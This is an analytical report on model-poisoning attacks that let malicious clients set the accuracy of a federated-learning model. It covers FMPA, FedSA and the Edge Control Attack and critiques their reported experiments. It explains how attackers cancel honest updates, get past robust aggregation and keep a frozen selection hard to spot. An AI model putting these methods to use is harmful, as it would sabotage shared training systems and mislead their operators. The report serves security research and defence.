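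With C = 0, the gap between the two is fairly small. The final accuracy is that of w*, and the attacker can measure it beforehand on the malicious clients' data. In Pan and colleagues' default CIFAR-10 experiment, five malicious clients had 1,000 images each. Even if the attacker used all 5,000 for testing, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

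Using C to choose a different accuracy is much less direct. Pan and colleagues adjusted C to aim for accuracies of 55%, 50%, 30% and 10% on CIFAR-10, where the target model had an accuracy of 60%. They did the same on MNIST, starting from a 90% model, and on Tiny ImageNet, starting from a 45% model. But C is a single number that shifts every weight and bias in the network by the same amount, C/k, and there is no set relationship between the size of that shift and the loss of accuracy.

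Some of the shift may have no effect on accuracy. In the last layer of an ordinary classifier, adding the same amount to every weight and bias changes the scores of all classes equally, so the class with the highest score stays the same. Any loss of accuracy must come from the earlier layers, where the effect depends on the network's other weights and on the image. The same C could therefore barely affect one model's accuracy but severely reduce another's.

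A suitable C probably exists in most cases. Accuracy usually changes in small steps as the shift grows, and a large enough shift should ruin the model, so accuracy should pass through 55% along the way. Pan and colleagues' other targets were all below the starting model's accuracy, which is consistent with this, since an arbitrary shift is much more likely to damage a model than to improve it. The attacker can look for a suitable value by shifting copies of w* and testing them on its own data. The precision then comes from search and measurement, as in FMPA, and the control law only moves the global model to the point the search found.

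The theorem doesn't guarantee the model's accuracy on the way to w* either. In the sliding phase, every parameter closes the same fraction of its gap in the same time, so the model moves in a straight line toward w*. A model partway along that line can be far worse than the models at both ends, as with McMahan and colleagues' two models for recognising digits. An attacker who trained w* from a different random start could choose a small k to make the change gradual and still cause a sudden collapse in accuracy, followed by a recovery.

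Using the accuracy gap itself as the error would not solve the problem, because an attacker who sees a gap of five points knows that the model is too accurate, but not which parameters to change or in which direction.

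## Replacement and sliding mode control compared by experiment

FedSA's theorem is about a point in parameter space, so only experiments can show how close the attack brings a model to a chosen accuracy. Pan and colleagues compared FedSA with FMPA and three denial-of-service attacks, apparently the only published experiment comparing replacement and sliding mode control. FedSA came much closer to its targets, but FMPA did so badly, even where its formula should be almost exact, that the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

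### How the test worked

Five of the 50 clients were malicious. Without an attack, AlexNet, an older image classifier, reached about 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a fully connected network reached about 98% on MNIST, and ResNet-50 reached about 55% on Tiny ImageNet. The server used plain averaging or one of eight robust rules: the median, trimmed mean, norm clipping, Bulyan, Multi-Krum, FLTrust, centred clipping and divide-and-conquer. Including FLTrust makes this test broader than that of Zhang and colleagues, who left out defences like it.

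FedSA used one target model per dataset, with an accuracy of 60%, 90% or 45% depending on the dataset, and changed C for the lower targets. FMPA had a separately prepared model for each target.

The other three attacks don't aim at a set accuracy, so FMPA is FedSA's only real competitor at controlling it. LIE (short for "A Little Is Enough") shifts each parameter of the average update by a small multiple of the spread between clients. Min-Sum works like Min-Max but limits the sum of the update's squared distances from the honest ones instead of its largest distance. The paper lists almost the same accuracies for these attacks whatever the target is. Under divide-and-conquer on CIFAR-10, for example, Min-Sum left the model at 54.95%, which the paper scores as a deviation of 8.42% when the target is 60%, 0.09% when it is 55% and 9.90% when it is 50%. Min-Sum came closer to the 55% target than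 FedSA, which reached 53.14%, but only because that target happened to be near the accuracy Min-Sum produces anyway.

### How close the attacks came

The table gives control errors in percentage points, averaged over the nine aggregation rules. The "no attack" column shows how far the model would have been from the target without an attack. The last column gives the average that Pan and colleagues report for FedSA, with each error divided by the target.

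| Target | No attack | FMPA | FedSA | FedSA's worst case | FedSA, relative deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 6.3 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 (median) | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 55% | 11.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 3.5 (median) | 2.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 16.3 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 (FLTrust) | 1.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 36.3 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 3.9 (FLTrust) | 4.43% |
| MNIST, 90% | 7.9 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 3.8 (centred clipping) | 1.62% |
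| MNIST, 85% | 12.9 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 (median) | 1.92% |
| MNIST, 80% | 17.9 | 23.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 (median) | 3.16% |
| MNIST, 50% | 47.9 | 22.6 | 3.7 | 8.3 (Multi-Krum) | 7.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 45% | 9.9 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 (plain averaging) | 2.64% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40% | 14.9 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 (FLTrust) | 2.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 35% | 19.9 | 12.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 (centred clipping) | 1.74% |

Across these 99 combinations of target and rule, FedSA missed the target by 1.5 points on average and FMPA by 11.8. FedSA came within one point in roughly half of them. Its closest results included 80.02% for a target of 80% on MNIST with Multi-Krum, where FMPA ended at 25.52%. Its worst result was also for a target of 80% on MNIST, where the median left the model at 69.70%. For a target of 50% on MNIST, it overshot with Multi-Krum (58.33%) and undershot with divide-and-conquer (42.43%). Misses of that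 size would be too large for an attacker who wants a rival's model to look only slightly disappointing.

Pan and colleagues also set target accuracies of 10% on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Random guessing achieves these accuracies, so an attack can reach them just by ruining the model. FedSA ended within one percentage point of the target in all 27 cases, but these cases test denial of service and are little evidence of precision.

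Dividing by the target also distorts comparisons between targets. FedSA's relative deviation on CIFAR-10 is 4.56% at the 10% target and 2.18% at the 60% target, so the first result looks twice as bad, even though its error is smaller in percentage points (0.5 compared with 1.3).

### Why FMPA did so badly

For four of the eleven targets in the table, FMPA's average error was larger than the error with no attack. This is strange because FMPA measures accuracy on its own data in every round.

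The results under plain averaging are the most puzzling, because the forecast is the only inexact part of FMPA's derivation there. In the original experiments, Zhang and colleagues missed their target accuracy by at most 0.43 points. Pan and colleagues aimed FMPA at 60% on CIFAR-10 and ended at 53.19%. With lower targets of 55% and 50%, the model ended higher, at 58.52% and 57.70%.

The two tests used different networks and different shares of malicious clients, 20% in the original and 10% here. Pan and colleagues call 10% the benchmark setting and cite the FMPA paper among others, but that paper's default is 20%. Under plain averaging, the smaller share should make little difference, because the attacker can double the amplification factor. The attacker would also have fewer images for validation, but with 2,500 images, half of what five clients hold, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard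 error of about one point, much too small to explain a miss of nearly seven points.

The attacker may have used the wrong amplification factor. The paper gives a "global learning rate" of 0.02 for CIFAR-10, 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet. If this is the server's learning rate η, the amplification factors are 500, 1,000 and 10,000. But with η = 0.001, twenty rounds of training would move the global model by a total of only 2% of one average update. A network could hardly reach 55% accuracy that way unless it was already well trained. The "global learning rate" is therefore probably something else, in which case the paper does not give η and a reader cannot work out the correct factor.

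It is similarly unclear how Pan and colleagues implemented FMPA's forecast. Their main text describes FMPA as starting from the current global model, a choice that Zhang and colleagues found always gave poor results, while their supplement correctly describes it as predicting the next global model. Pan and colleagues also do not report the smoothing constant α, and a badly chosen α can make the forecast swing from round to round, as in the one-parameter example. Such swings would explain why lower targets sometimes produced higher accuracies, but they would also be a weakness of FMPA itself.

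One reason to trust the baseline is that Leo Yu Zhang co-wrote both papers, so the FedSA team had access to someone who knew FMPA well. Still, some of the numbers look wrong. Under divide-and-conquer on MNIST, with a target of 85%, the model attacked by FMPA reached 99.47%, compared with 97.96% without an attack. On CIFAR-10 at 30%, FMPA's accuracy is exactly 27.05% under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, although these rules work quite differently. The comparison lists one accuracy for each case with no margin of error, so readers can't tell how much the results vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues gave margins of 0.08 to 0.86 points.

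### Whether FedSA reached its target model

According to the theorem, with C = 0 the global model should converge to w* whatever the aggregation rule, so its final accuracy should be the same under all nine rules. On CIFAR-10, where the target model had an accuracy of 60%, the final accuracies ranged from 57.22% to 62.18%. They ranged from 88.22% to 93.80% on MNIST and from 43.06% to 47.88% on Tiny ImageNet. Unless the researchers prepared a different target model for each rule, the global model often did not converge to w*.

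This is not surprising for aggregation rules that break the theorem's assumptions, such as the median. But FedSA's largest miss for the 45% target on Tiny ImageNet was under plain averaging, which meets the assumption about the aggregation rule. The model ended at 47.88%, between the target and its normal accuracy of 56.58%. Training lasted only 20 rounds, so it may have stopped before the model reached the target.

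At the lower targets, errors on CIFAR-10 were about the same as at the targets where C = 0, and errors on Tiny ImageNet were smaller. This is surprising because no formula links C to accuracy. The researchers must have searched for suitable values of C, but the paper doesn't explain how. If they ran the whole attack several times and kept the value that gave the best test accuracy, the small errors would partly reflect this tuning, which a real attacker could not repeat on a competitor's system.

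Under norm clipping, FedSA still held CIFAR-10 accuracy at 29.26%, against a target of 30%. The server's limit on update length was probably too loose to protect the model, but the paper doesn't state the limit. To hold the model still, the five malicious updates have to cancel the 45 honest ones, so each malicious update must be at least nine times as long as the average honest update. Clipping prevents this unless the limit is loose or the honest updates already cancel each other almost completely, which is unlikely for a model held far below the accuracy it could reach.

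### The 5,226-fold advantage

Pan and colleagues report that FedSA improves on FMPA by up to 5,226 times. The figure almost certainly comes from Tiny ImageNet with a target of 0.5%, where FMPA left one model at 52.76%, a relative deviation of 10,452%. FedSA's smallest deviation was 2%, and 10,452 divided by 2 is 5,226.

Dividing by the small target of 0.5 inflates both percentages but doesn't change their ratio, which is still 5,226 when the errors are measured in points (52.26 and 0.01). The ratio is so large because FedSA's error is almost zero. Tiny ImageNet has 10,000 test images, so 0.01 points is a single image. If the attacked model had guessed one more or one fewer image correctly, the ratio could have halved or become infinite. The eightfold difference in average error is a much better measure of what the experiment found, though it depends on the same doubtful FMPA results.

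### What "undetected" means here

According to the paper, FedSA evades every aggregation rule and FMPA is often caught. The paper infers both from the final accuracy. It doesn't report how many malicious updates the filters removed or how far those updates were from the honest ones.

The inference is unreliable. Pan and colleagues write that, for the 45% target on Tiny ImageNet, every rule except the median, centred clipping and divide-and-conquer detected FMPA. That would include plain averaging, which has no way to detect an attack. It would also include Bulyan, under which FMPA missed the target by lowering accuracy far too much, to 3.72%. If Bulyan had filtered out the attack, accuracy would have stayed near 56%.

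Accuracy fell well below normal under every aggregation rule, so FedSA's updates did have an effect. But a filter can discard many malicious updates and still let through enough to change the model. A server can also detect an unusual update that the aggregation rule doesn't remove.

### Fixed objectives and uncontrolled speed

Pan and colleagues argue that replacement is inflexible because the attacker's objective "cannot be dynamically adjusted once the attack is initiated". This is true of a single replacement, as in the original backdoor attack, but not of FMPA, which prepares a new model in every round. The attacker can change the objective just by using a different τ in the next round, which is arguably simpler than changing C because τ is already an accuracy.

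Their criticism about speed is partly right, since FMPA has no setting like FedSA's k. But an attacker could lower τ by half a point each round to bring the accuracy down gradually. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a schedule, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work. An attacker who joins from the beginning may not need a schedule, because FMPA barely interferes until the model reaches τ.

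FedSA took slightly more computing time than FMPA, even though it can reuse one target model while FMPA retrains in every round. On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, the runs took about 38 minutes with each of the three denial-of-service attacks, 56 minutes with FMPA and just over an hour with FedSA. Pan and colleagues attribute this to FedSA's "more complex optimization process", although the published control law is a formula with nothing to optimise from round to round. They add that FedSA can save communication rounds by adjusting its speed, but they don't report how many rounds either attack needed.

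### Tests of other conditions

Further tests varied one condition at a time, including k. FedSA still reached a 55% target when the malicious share ranged from 5% to 20%. It also came closer to the target than the other attacks with 100, 150 and 200 clients. Pan and colleagues describe its results as more stable when the server selected only some of the clients in each round.

They also varied how unevenly the data were spread. At the most extreme setting, each client's 1,000 images came from only one or two of the ten classes. This is a demanding test because five such clients may lack examples of some classes, which makes it hard for the attacker to measure a model's overall accuracy. FedSA remained closer to the target than its competitors throughout.

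The paper presents these results as graphs, all for CIFAR-10, and many use Multi-Krum with a 60% target. That is one of FedSA's easier cases, with an error of only 0.59 points in the main comparison. The graphs do not show whether the large errors on MNIST would shrink with more malicious clients or grow with more uneven data.

### Code and replication

No independent team appears to have replicated either attack by December 2026, and neither paper links to released code. The FedSA paper is the only later work that clearly tests FMPA's accuracy control, and no later work seems to test FedSA. The 2025 framework by Li, Zhang and colleagues would not be an independent check, because several of FMPA's inventors worked on it.

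Chen and colleagues discuss both attacks but did not run them, because neither applies to ranking-based federated learning. Leo Yu Zhang is also an author of that paper, and Yanjun Zhang worked on both it and FedSA. Even so, it describes FedSA's error as a gap in accuracy, not in parameters. If the attacker did use measured accuracy during the runs, perhaps to adjust C, that could explain how FedSA came close to its targets under rules that the theorem does not cover, but the published algorithm contains no such step. A team trying to reproduce the results would first have to find out whether the attacker used accuracy this way. It would also need the values of C, k and β and the method for estimating the honest clients' push.

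## Setting the accuracy of ranking-based federated learning

FMPA and FedSA depend on scaling up the malicious clients' updates. In federated rank learning, clients send a ranking of the network's connections instead of parameter changes, and a ranking can't be scaled. Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed the method in *FRL* (2021), mainly as a defence against denial of service. An attacker can still control the accuracy of a model trained this way. The published control errors are smaller than those for FMPA or FedSA, although some of this precision probably comes from how the experiments measured accuracy.

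### How clients vote on connections

The server picks a random seed, and every client uses it to build the same neural network with the same random weights. These weights never change. Training only decides which connections to keep, on the theory that a large random network contains a smaller one that performs about as well as a trained network.

In each round, the selected clients receive the global ranking, which orders the connections in each layer from least to most important. Each client gives the connections scores that match this order and then trains the scores on its own data. A connection's score rises if including it lowers the loss. The client sorts the connections by their new scores and sends back the new ranking.

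The server gives the least important connection in each client's ranking 0 points, the next one 1 point, and so on. It adds up the points from all clients and sorts the totals to get the new global ranking. The top-ranked half of the connections in each layer forms the working network. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 85.4% under plain averaging, and each client exchanged about a third less data with the server.

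### Why a client cannot scale its vote

Suppose a layer has four connections, A to D, and the server keeps two. Three honest clients rank them A, B, C, D, from most to least important, and a fourth ranks them A, C, B, D. The table shows the total points for different votes by a fifth client.

| Connection | Four honest clients only | Fifth client votes A, B, C, D | Fifth client votes D, C, B, A | Fifth client votes C, A, D, B |
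|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Server keeps | – | A and B | A and B | A and C |

The fifth client can't get D into the network because it can give D at most 3 points, and B already has 7. If clients sent their scores and the server averaged them, the fifth client could give D a score of 1,000 and decide the outcome alone. Mozaffari and colleagues tested both versions in *Every Vote Counts* (2023), the peer-reviewed account of the method. When a tenth of the clients were malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.0% with averaged scores but only to 79.0% with rankings.

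FMPA doesn't apply here because its formula produces a parameter change multiplied by γ, and a ranking can't contain either. FedSA, the attack by Pan and colleagues, requires knowing how the global model responds to a small change in the malicious updates, but a small change in a client's scores usually leaves its ranking unchanged until two connections swap places. Chen and colleagues add that clients never see a global score for each connection, so an attacker can't calculate a correction to the scores.

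### Connections near the boundary

Mozaffari and colleagues considered reversing the honest order the worst possible attack. In the example, the reversed vote is D, C, B, A, and it changes nothing. The malicious client uses its most extreme votes on A and D, on which the honest clients agree, and barely moves B and C, which are close enough to swap.

*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger attack based on this observation, called Vulnerable Edge Manipulation (VEM). VEM first identifies the connections whose totals are close enough to the selection boundary for the malicious clients to push them across. With one malicious client among 25, these were 10% of the connections on CIFAR-10 and 11% on MNIST. When 40% of clients were malicious, all connections were vulnerable. The attacker then searches for the rankings of these connections that change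 their totals most. With 20% of clients malicious, VEM cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to about 24%, while the reversed order cut it to about 73%.

VEM aims for as much damage as possible, so it cannot stop at a chosen accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured it against five target accuracies on Fashion-MNIST and found control errors between 3.5 and 14.7 points. They say the error grows with the target, but the attacked model probably ended up near 55% accuracy whatever the target was. For targets of 60%, 65% and 70%, subtracting the reported error gives 54.9%, 55.3% and 55.3%.

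### The Edge Control Attack

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues published the Edge Control Attack, the first accuracy-control attack on federated rank learning. The attacker waits until the global model first reaches accuracy τ, then saves the model's ranking as the target and replaces it if a later ranking comes closer to τ.

The attacker therefore doesn't have to construct a target model, because honest training produces one on its way to a higher accuracy. But the malicious clients have to join before the model passes the target accuracy. Under the published algorithm, an attacker who aimed for 70% but joined when the model was already at 84% would save the 84% ranking and hold the model there.

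From then on, the attacker estimates in each round how the honest clients will vote. The simplest estimate is the last global ranking, since clients start from it and train only briefly. The attacker then finds the connections on which the estimated selection differs from the target. The malicious ranking puts those the target excludes at the bottom and those it includes at the top. If a connection crosses the selection boundary in one round, the change appears in the next estimate, and the malicious clients vote the connection back.

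The attacker also tries to prevent such crossings by reversing the order of the remaining connections within each half of the malicious ranking. Connections just outside the selection move to the bottom, and those just inside it move to the top. This keeps the same half selected but moves the connections that were closest to the boundary as far apart as possible.

Suppose each client ranks a layer's 1,000 connections from 0 (least important) to 999 (most important), and the server adds up the ranks and selects the 500 connections with the highest totals. Twenty honest clients agree on the order, and five malicious clients reverse the order within each half. In the honest ranking, the connection at position 499 just misses selection and the one at 500 just makes it. If all 25 clients were honest, the totals for these two connections would differ by 25 points. The malicious clients give the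 first connection 0 points and the second 999, which widens the gap to 5,015. To swap the two, the honest clients would have to rank the first about 250 places above the second, on average, in a single round.

The server sends out only the order of the connections, not their totals, so the malicious clients have to recreate the gap every round. For the same reason, honest clients can't narrow the gap gradually. They can vote an outside connection up to the boundary over many rounds, but it still has to cross the whole gap in a single round.

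In ranking-based federated learning, the weights are fixed, so the working network stays exactly the same as long as no connection enters or leaves it. The attacker can therefore hold the model at precisely the accuracy of the saved ranking. FMPA can only keep the parameters near their target, and any difference can affect accuracy.

### Which connections the attacker can move

Chen and colleagues prove a lemma about how far from the boundary a connection can be and still be within the attacker's reach. Write n for the number of connections in the layer, k for the selected fraction and α for the malicious share, m/N. (FMPA's smoothing constant is also called α but has nothing to do with this one.) The malicious clients can move a connection across the boundary if its position in the honest ranking satisfies

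(kn − α(n − 1)) / (1 − α) ≤ position < kn / (1 − α).

The proof compares the average points per client with the boundary at kn. To push a connection out, the malicious clients give it 0 points, so its average is (1 − α) times its honest position. That average must be below kn, which gives the upper limit. To bring a connection in, they each give it n − 1 points, and its average must reach kn, which gives the lower limit.

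With 1,000 connections, half of them selected and 20% of the clients malicious, the limits are

(500 − 0.2 × 999) / 0.8 ≈ 375 and 500 / 0.8 = 625.

The attacker can therefore reach about 250 connections, a quarter of the layer. At a malicious share of 5% it can reach about 50, and at 1% about ten. These are usually the ones that matter, because the connections most likely to cross the boundary in any round are already close to it. Chen and colleagues model their positions as a bell curve around the boundary and estimate that the attacker can move even the furthest of them with a probability above 40% at a malicious share of 5%, and close to 100% at a share somewhere between 10% and 20%.

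The lemma assumes that honest clients roughly agree on the order. When they disagree, their totals bunch together in the middle, and attackers can push more connections across the selection boundary. The lemma also overstates what attackers can do by allowing every connection an extreme position, although only one can be last in any ranking. If 50 connections have to go to the bottom, one of them gets 49 points instead of 0, and the upper limit falls from 625 to about 613. The printed formula is correct only when half the connections are selected, because the boundary is at (1 − k)n.

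Chen and colleagues report a "96% non-overlap" between the connections their attack moves and those VEM treats as vulnerable. This probably means that holding a model in place requires moving only a few of the connections within reach. It can't mean that nearly all the moved connections are out of reach, because that would contradict their own theory.

### How precise the attack was

The main experiments had 1,000 clients with uneven data, a fifth of them malicious, and the server selected 25 in each round. The attack ran for 500 rounds after the model reached τ. Chen and colleagues tested nine aggregation rules:

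- the ordinary vote, Multi-Krum, AFA, divide-and-conquer and FLTrust
- FABA, which repeatedly discards the ranking furthest from the average
- three versions of a rule that checks each client's ranking on clean data.

They left out norm clipping because all rankings of a layer contain the same numbers and therefore have the same norm. They also left out the median and trimmed mean, although a server could sort connections by the median of their positions instead of the sum.

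For comparison, the paper includes an on-off attack, in which malicious clients send random rankings whenever accuracy is above τ and stop when it falls below. The table gives control errors in percentage points, averaged over the nine rules from the individual results. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten letters and digits.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Target | Edge Control Attack | On-off attack |
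|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84–85% | 80% | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84–85% | 75% | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84–85% | 70% | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| EMNIST | 87% | 80% | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| EMNIST | 87% | 75% | 0.31 | 4.8 |
| EMNIST | 87% | 70% | 0.45 | 9.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91% | 85% | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91% | 80% | 0.23 | 5.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91% | 75% | 0.64 | 9.9 |

The Edge Control Attack missed its target accuracy by 0.224 percentage points on average, and always by less than one point. Divide-and-conquer was the most resistant aggregation rule, with an average error of 0.45 points. On Fashion-MNIST, errors were larger for lower targets, reaching 1.95 points at a target of 50%, but on CIFAR-10 they stayed below 0.4 points even at a target of 40%. The total number of clients had almost no effect on the error.

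The on-off attack produced the expected swings on CIFAR-10, especially at targets of 10% and 20%. On the other two datasets, it seems to have failed for a different reason. For Fashion-MNIST, the target plus the error is about 85% for both lower targets, which suggests that random rankings were too weak to lower the model's accuracy below 85%. The attack would then have been on nearly all the time. A fairer test would switch a stronger attack such as VEM on and off, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

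The reported errors may also understate the swings in accuracy. On EMNIST with FLTrust and a target of 80%, the on-off attack has an error of 0.16 points with a margin of 1.13. That is hard to explain unless the error is the gap between τ and the average accuracy over many rounds, in which case highs and lows cancel out.

### Two doubts about the precision

The Edge Control Attack's errors are smaller than the attacker's own data should allow. An attacker with the data of a fifth of the CIFAR-10 clients can measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of about 0.4 points, but the average control error at that target was 0.02 points, or two test images in 10,000. The simulated attacker probably chose its target ranking using the same test images that the researchers used to score the attack. The published algorithm doesn't specify which data to use for the global model's accuracy. A real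 attacker with a fifth of the clients would probably miss the target by a few tenths of a point, which is still very precise.

The results for small malicious shares are harder to accept. With 1% of the clients malicious, Chen and colleagues report an average error of 0.823 points on CIFAR-10. But if ten clients in 1,000 are malicious, a random selection of 25 contains none of them in about 78% of rounds. Honest training in those rounds should raise the accuracy of a model held at 70% well above its target, yet the reported errors at 70% were between 0.68 and 0.91 points. One explanation is that the simulation put at least one malicious client into every round, which would make the actual share 4%. Ten clients would also have only about 500 images between them, too few to reliably measure accuracy to within a point.

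Chen and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can check both points.

### What a frozen selection could reveal

Neither Chen et al. nor Gong et al. tested whether a server could recognise a frozen selection. The possible signs below are inferences from how the attack works.

The most obvious sign of the attack is that connections stop crossing the boundary as soon as the model reaches τ, even though honest clients keep voting for changes. The server could see this by comparing successive global rankings. Accuracy would also become unusually steady. At the 80% target on CIFAR-10, the reported margins were between 0.02 and 0.16 points, and accuracy fluctuates more than that in normal training.

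The Edge Control Attack would also leave a gap in the vote totals. In Gong and colleagues' runs without an attack, the distances between connections and the boundary started at zero, so some connections normally sit right next to it, but the attack clears that space. A server could look for the gap even if secure aggregation hid the individual rankings, because it needs only the sum of the votes.

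If the server can see individual rankings, the reversed halves should stand out. A ranking with both halves reversed has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the original order, where 1 means identical, whereas Gong and colleagues say honest rankings stay relatively close to the last global ranking. The malicious clients also calculate their rankings from the same information, so they would send identical copies unless they added noise. FoolsGold, a rule that gives less weight to clients that resemble each other, might catch this. Gong and colleagues found it didn't stop VEM, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it.

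It is therefore surprising that Multi-Krum and the other distance-based rules did so little. The way the researchers applied them may be part of the reason. Gong and colleagues applied such rules directly to the rankings, which they define as lists of connection numbers in order of importance. The numbers are only labels, so if two clients' lists differ only in the order of adjacent entries 3 and 900, the lists look far apart even though the clients almost agree. Comparing each connection's position in the rankings would avoid this, but Chen and colleagues don't say which form they used.

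Gong and colleagues also designed a defence for rankings. The server checks how much each client's selected half overlaps with everyone else's and removes the group with the least overlap. This defence hardly weakened VEM and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about ten points when there was no attack. It would probably do even worse against the Edge Control Attack, whose malicious rankings select almost the same half as the current global model. The server would then be more likely to remove honest clients with unusual data.

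An attacker could make a frozen selection less obvious by widening the gap by a smaller amount, or by letting a few connections that have little effect on accuracy cross it. Either change would probably make the attacker's control less precise.

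## The trade-off between speed, precision and concealment

An attacker who wants to control a model's accuracy has to bring the global model to the target and then keep it there while honest clients' training pulls it away. Approaching the target more slowly allows smaller updates, but holding the model there requires updates of a fixed size, which depends on the malicious share, not on the route taken to the target. The attack papers do not calculate this size, so the formulas in the next three subsections are this report's own, derived from the averaging equation.

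### The effort of holding a model still

Write v for the mean of the honest clients' updates in a round and u for the mean of the malicious ones. Under plain averaging,

w_(t+1) = w_t + (η/N) × [m × u + (N − m) × v].

The model stays where it is only if the bracket is zero, which gives

u = −((N − m)/m) × v.

The holding effort is the average update u that malicious clients must send to cancel the honest updates and keep the global model in place. At a malicious share of 10%, u is nine times as long as the mean honest update and points the opposite way. It is four times as long at 20% and 99 times as long at 1%. The server's learning rate doesn't affect u because it scales both groups' updates equally. The malicious clients can send different updates, but at least one must be as long as u or longer because their average must equal u.

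Replacement and sliding mode control need the same effort to hold the model at w*. FMPA's formula reduces to the one above if its forecast is accurate, the model is already at w*, and the malicious clients' own data give a typical honest update. FedSA's control law gives the same update when its error, its switching term and C are all zero, because only the term that cancels the honest clients' push remains.

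The formula depends on v, not accuracy, so two equally accurate models can take very different amounts of effort to hold in place. Honest training hardly changes a backdoored model, so v is small and the attacker needs little or no effort to maintain the backdoor. A model kept ten points below its normal accuracy usually has a large v that points in the same direction every round.

When clients are selected at random, the size of the update each malicious client must send to hold the model in place varies from round to round. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, simulated 40 vehicles, four of them malicious, with ten selected in each round. If one of the ten is malicious, it has to send an update nine times the size of the mean honest update, and if two are, each has to send one four times the size. In about 30% of rounds,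 no malicious vehicle is selected, so the attacker cannot counter the honest updates.

### Fast and slow approaches

If the attacker wants the model to move by d in a round, the averaging equation gives

u = γ × d − ((N − m)/m) × v.

The first term pays for the movement and the second for holding. Spreading the journey over more rounds shrinks only the first.

The table applies this to the one-parameter example, in which the attacker moves the model from 1 to 0 with one malicious client in ten. The last column gives the typical distance between the model and the target after the approach, if the honest updates also have a random part that is independent from round to round and that the attacker cannot predict. The distance is given as a multiple of the shift that this random part causes in one round.

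| Share of the gap closed per round | Rounds until the model is below 0.1 | Largest malicious update | Wandering around the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (replacement every round) | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 11 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9% | 25 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 45 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

The malicious client's largest update has size 10 under replacement and 2.0 on the slower path from the earlier FedSA example. Both attacks then need an update of size 0.9 every round to hold the model at the target. If the client instead closes 9% of the remaining distance each round, it sends −0.9 from the first round to the last. Going slower than that does not lower the peak further, because the largest update is then the one needed to hold the model at the target.

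Pan and colleagues argue that controlling speed makes FedSA stealthier, since a robust aggregation rule is more likely to detect a rapid attack. This is true while the model is moving toward its target. Once the model has arrived, a server that could detect the updates holding it there would have as good a chance against FedSA as against model replacement, in every round.

Slower correction is also less precise. An attacker who corrects the whole error each round is left with only the latest round's random shift, while one who corrects a fifth of it is also left with what remains of earlier shifts. But more precise correction requires larger malicious updates. In the example, the part of the update that responds to random shifts is typically ten times the size of one such shift with full correction, and 3.3 times with 20% correction. This part is added to the steady −0.9.

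### What clipping leaves within reach

Suppose the server shortens every update that is longer than B. The m malicious clients can then contribute at most m × B against the honest clients' (N − m) × v, so they can hold the model only where

length of v ≤ B × m/(N − m).

At a malicious share of 10%, the attacker can hold the model only at points where the mean honest update is no longer than a ninth of the limit, B. At 20%, the mean honest update can be up to a quarter of B. The points that meet this condition form the reachable region. In the one-parameter example with B = 0.5, the malicious client can hold the model at 0.44 but no lower. It can reach 0 only if B is at least 0.9.

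The limit also caps the attack's speed, since the malicious clients can move the model by at most ηmB/N in a round, minus whatever the honest clients undo. Near the edge of the reachable region, the malicious clients need almost all of the permitted push to counteract the honest clients' updates, so the model approaches the target very slowly.

Small accuracy losses late in training are the easiest for an attacker to maintain. Near convergence the honest updates largely cancel each other out, and v grows again only as the attacker moves the model away from the honest optimum. If the loss is quadratic, v grows in proportion to the distance from the optimum and the excess loss grows with the square of that distance, so holding a model at four times the excess loss takes twice the effort. Raising the malicious share from 10% to 20% increases the permitted v by a factor of 2.25, which puts about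 five times as much excess loss within reach. These ratios indicate only the trend, because the loss of a real network is not quadratic and accuracy follows loss only loosely.

The published measurements agree with the trend but do not isolate its cause. In Zhang and colleagues' accuracy-control test, the control error rose with the intended drop in accuracy under all nine aggregation rules. But it also rose under plain averaging, which puts no limit on effort, so part of the increase must come from something else, such as forecasts that fit the altered model less well.

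A server can shrink the reachable region only so far by tightening the limit B. Once B is smaller than the length of every honest update, clipping gives all updates the same length. B then cancels out of the condition, which depends only on how well the honest updates agree in direction. Lowering B further slows the attacker and the honest clients equally.

### Cover from honest clients' differences

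How conspicuous a holding update is depends on how much honest updates vary. Its distance from the mean honest update is N/m times the length of v, or ten times when 10% of clients are malicious and five times when 20% are. This makes it an outlier unless honest updates typically lie that far from their mean too.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, were the first to show how large a change an attacker can hide within this scatter. Their attack, LIE, shifts every parameter by a small multiple of the standard deviation between workers, whereas earlier attacks and defences assumed that a harmful update has to be far from the others. Baruch et al. assume that all workers draw their data from the same distribution, which lets the attacker estimate the mean and standard deviation from the malicious workers' data alone.

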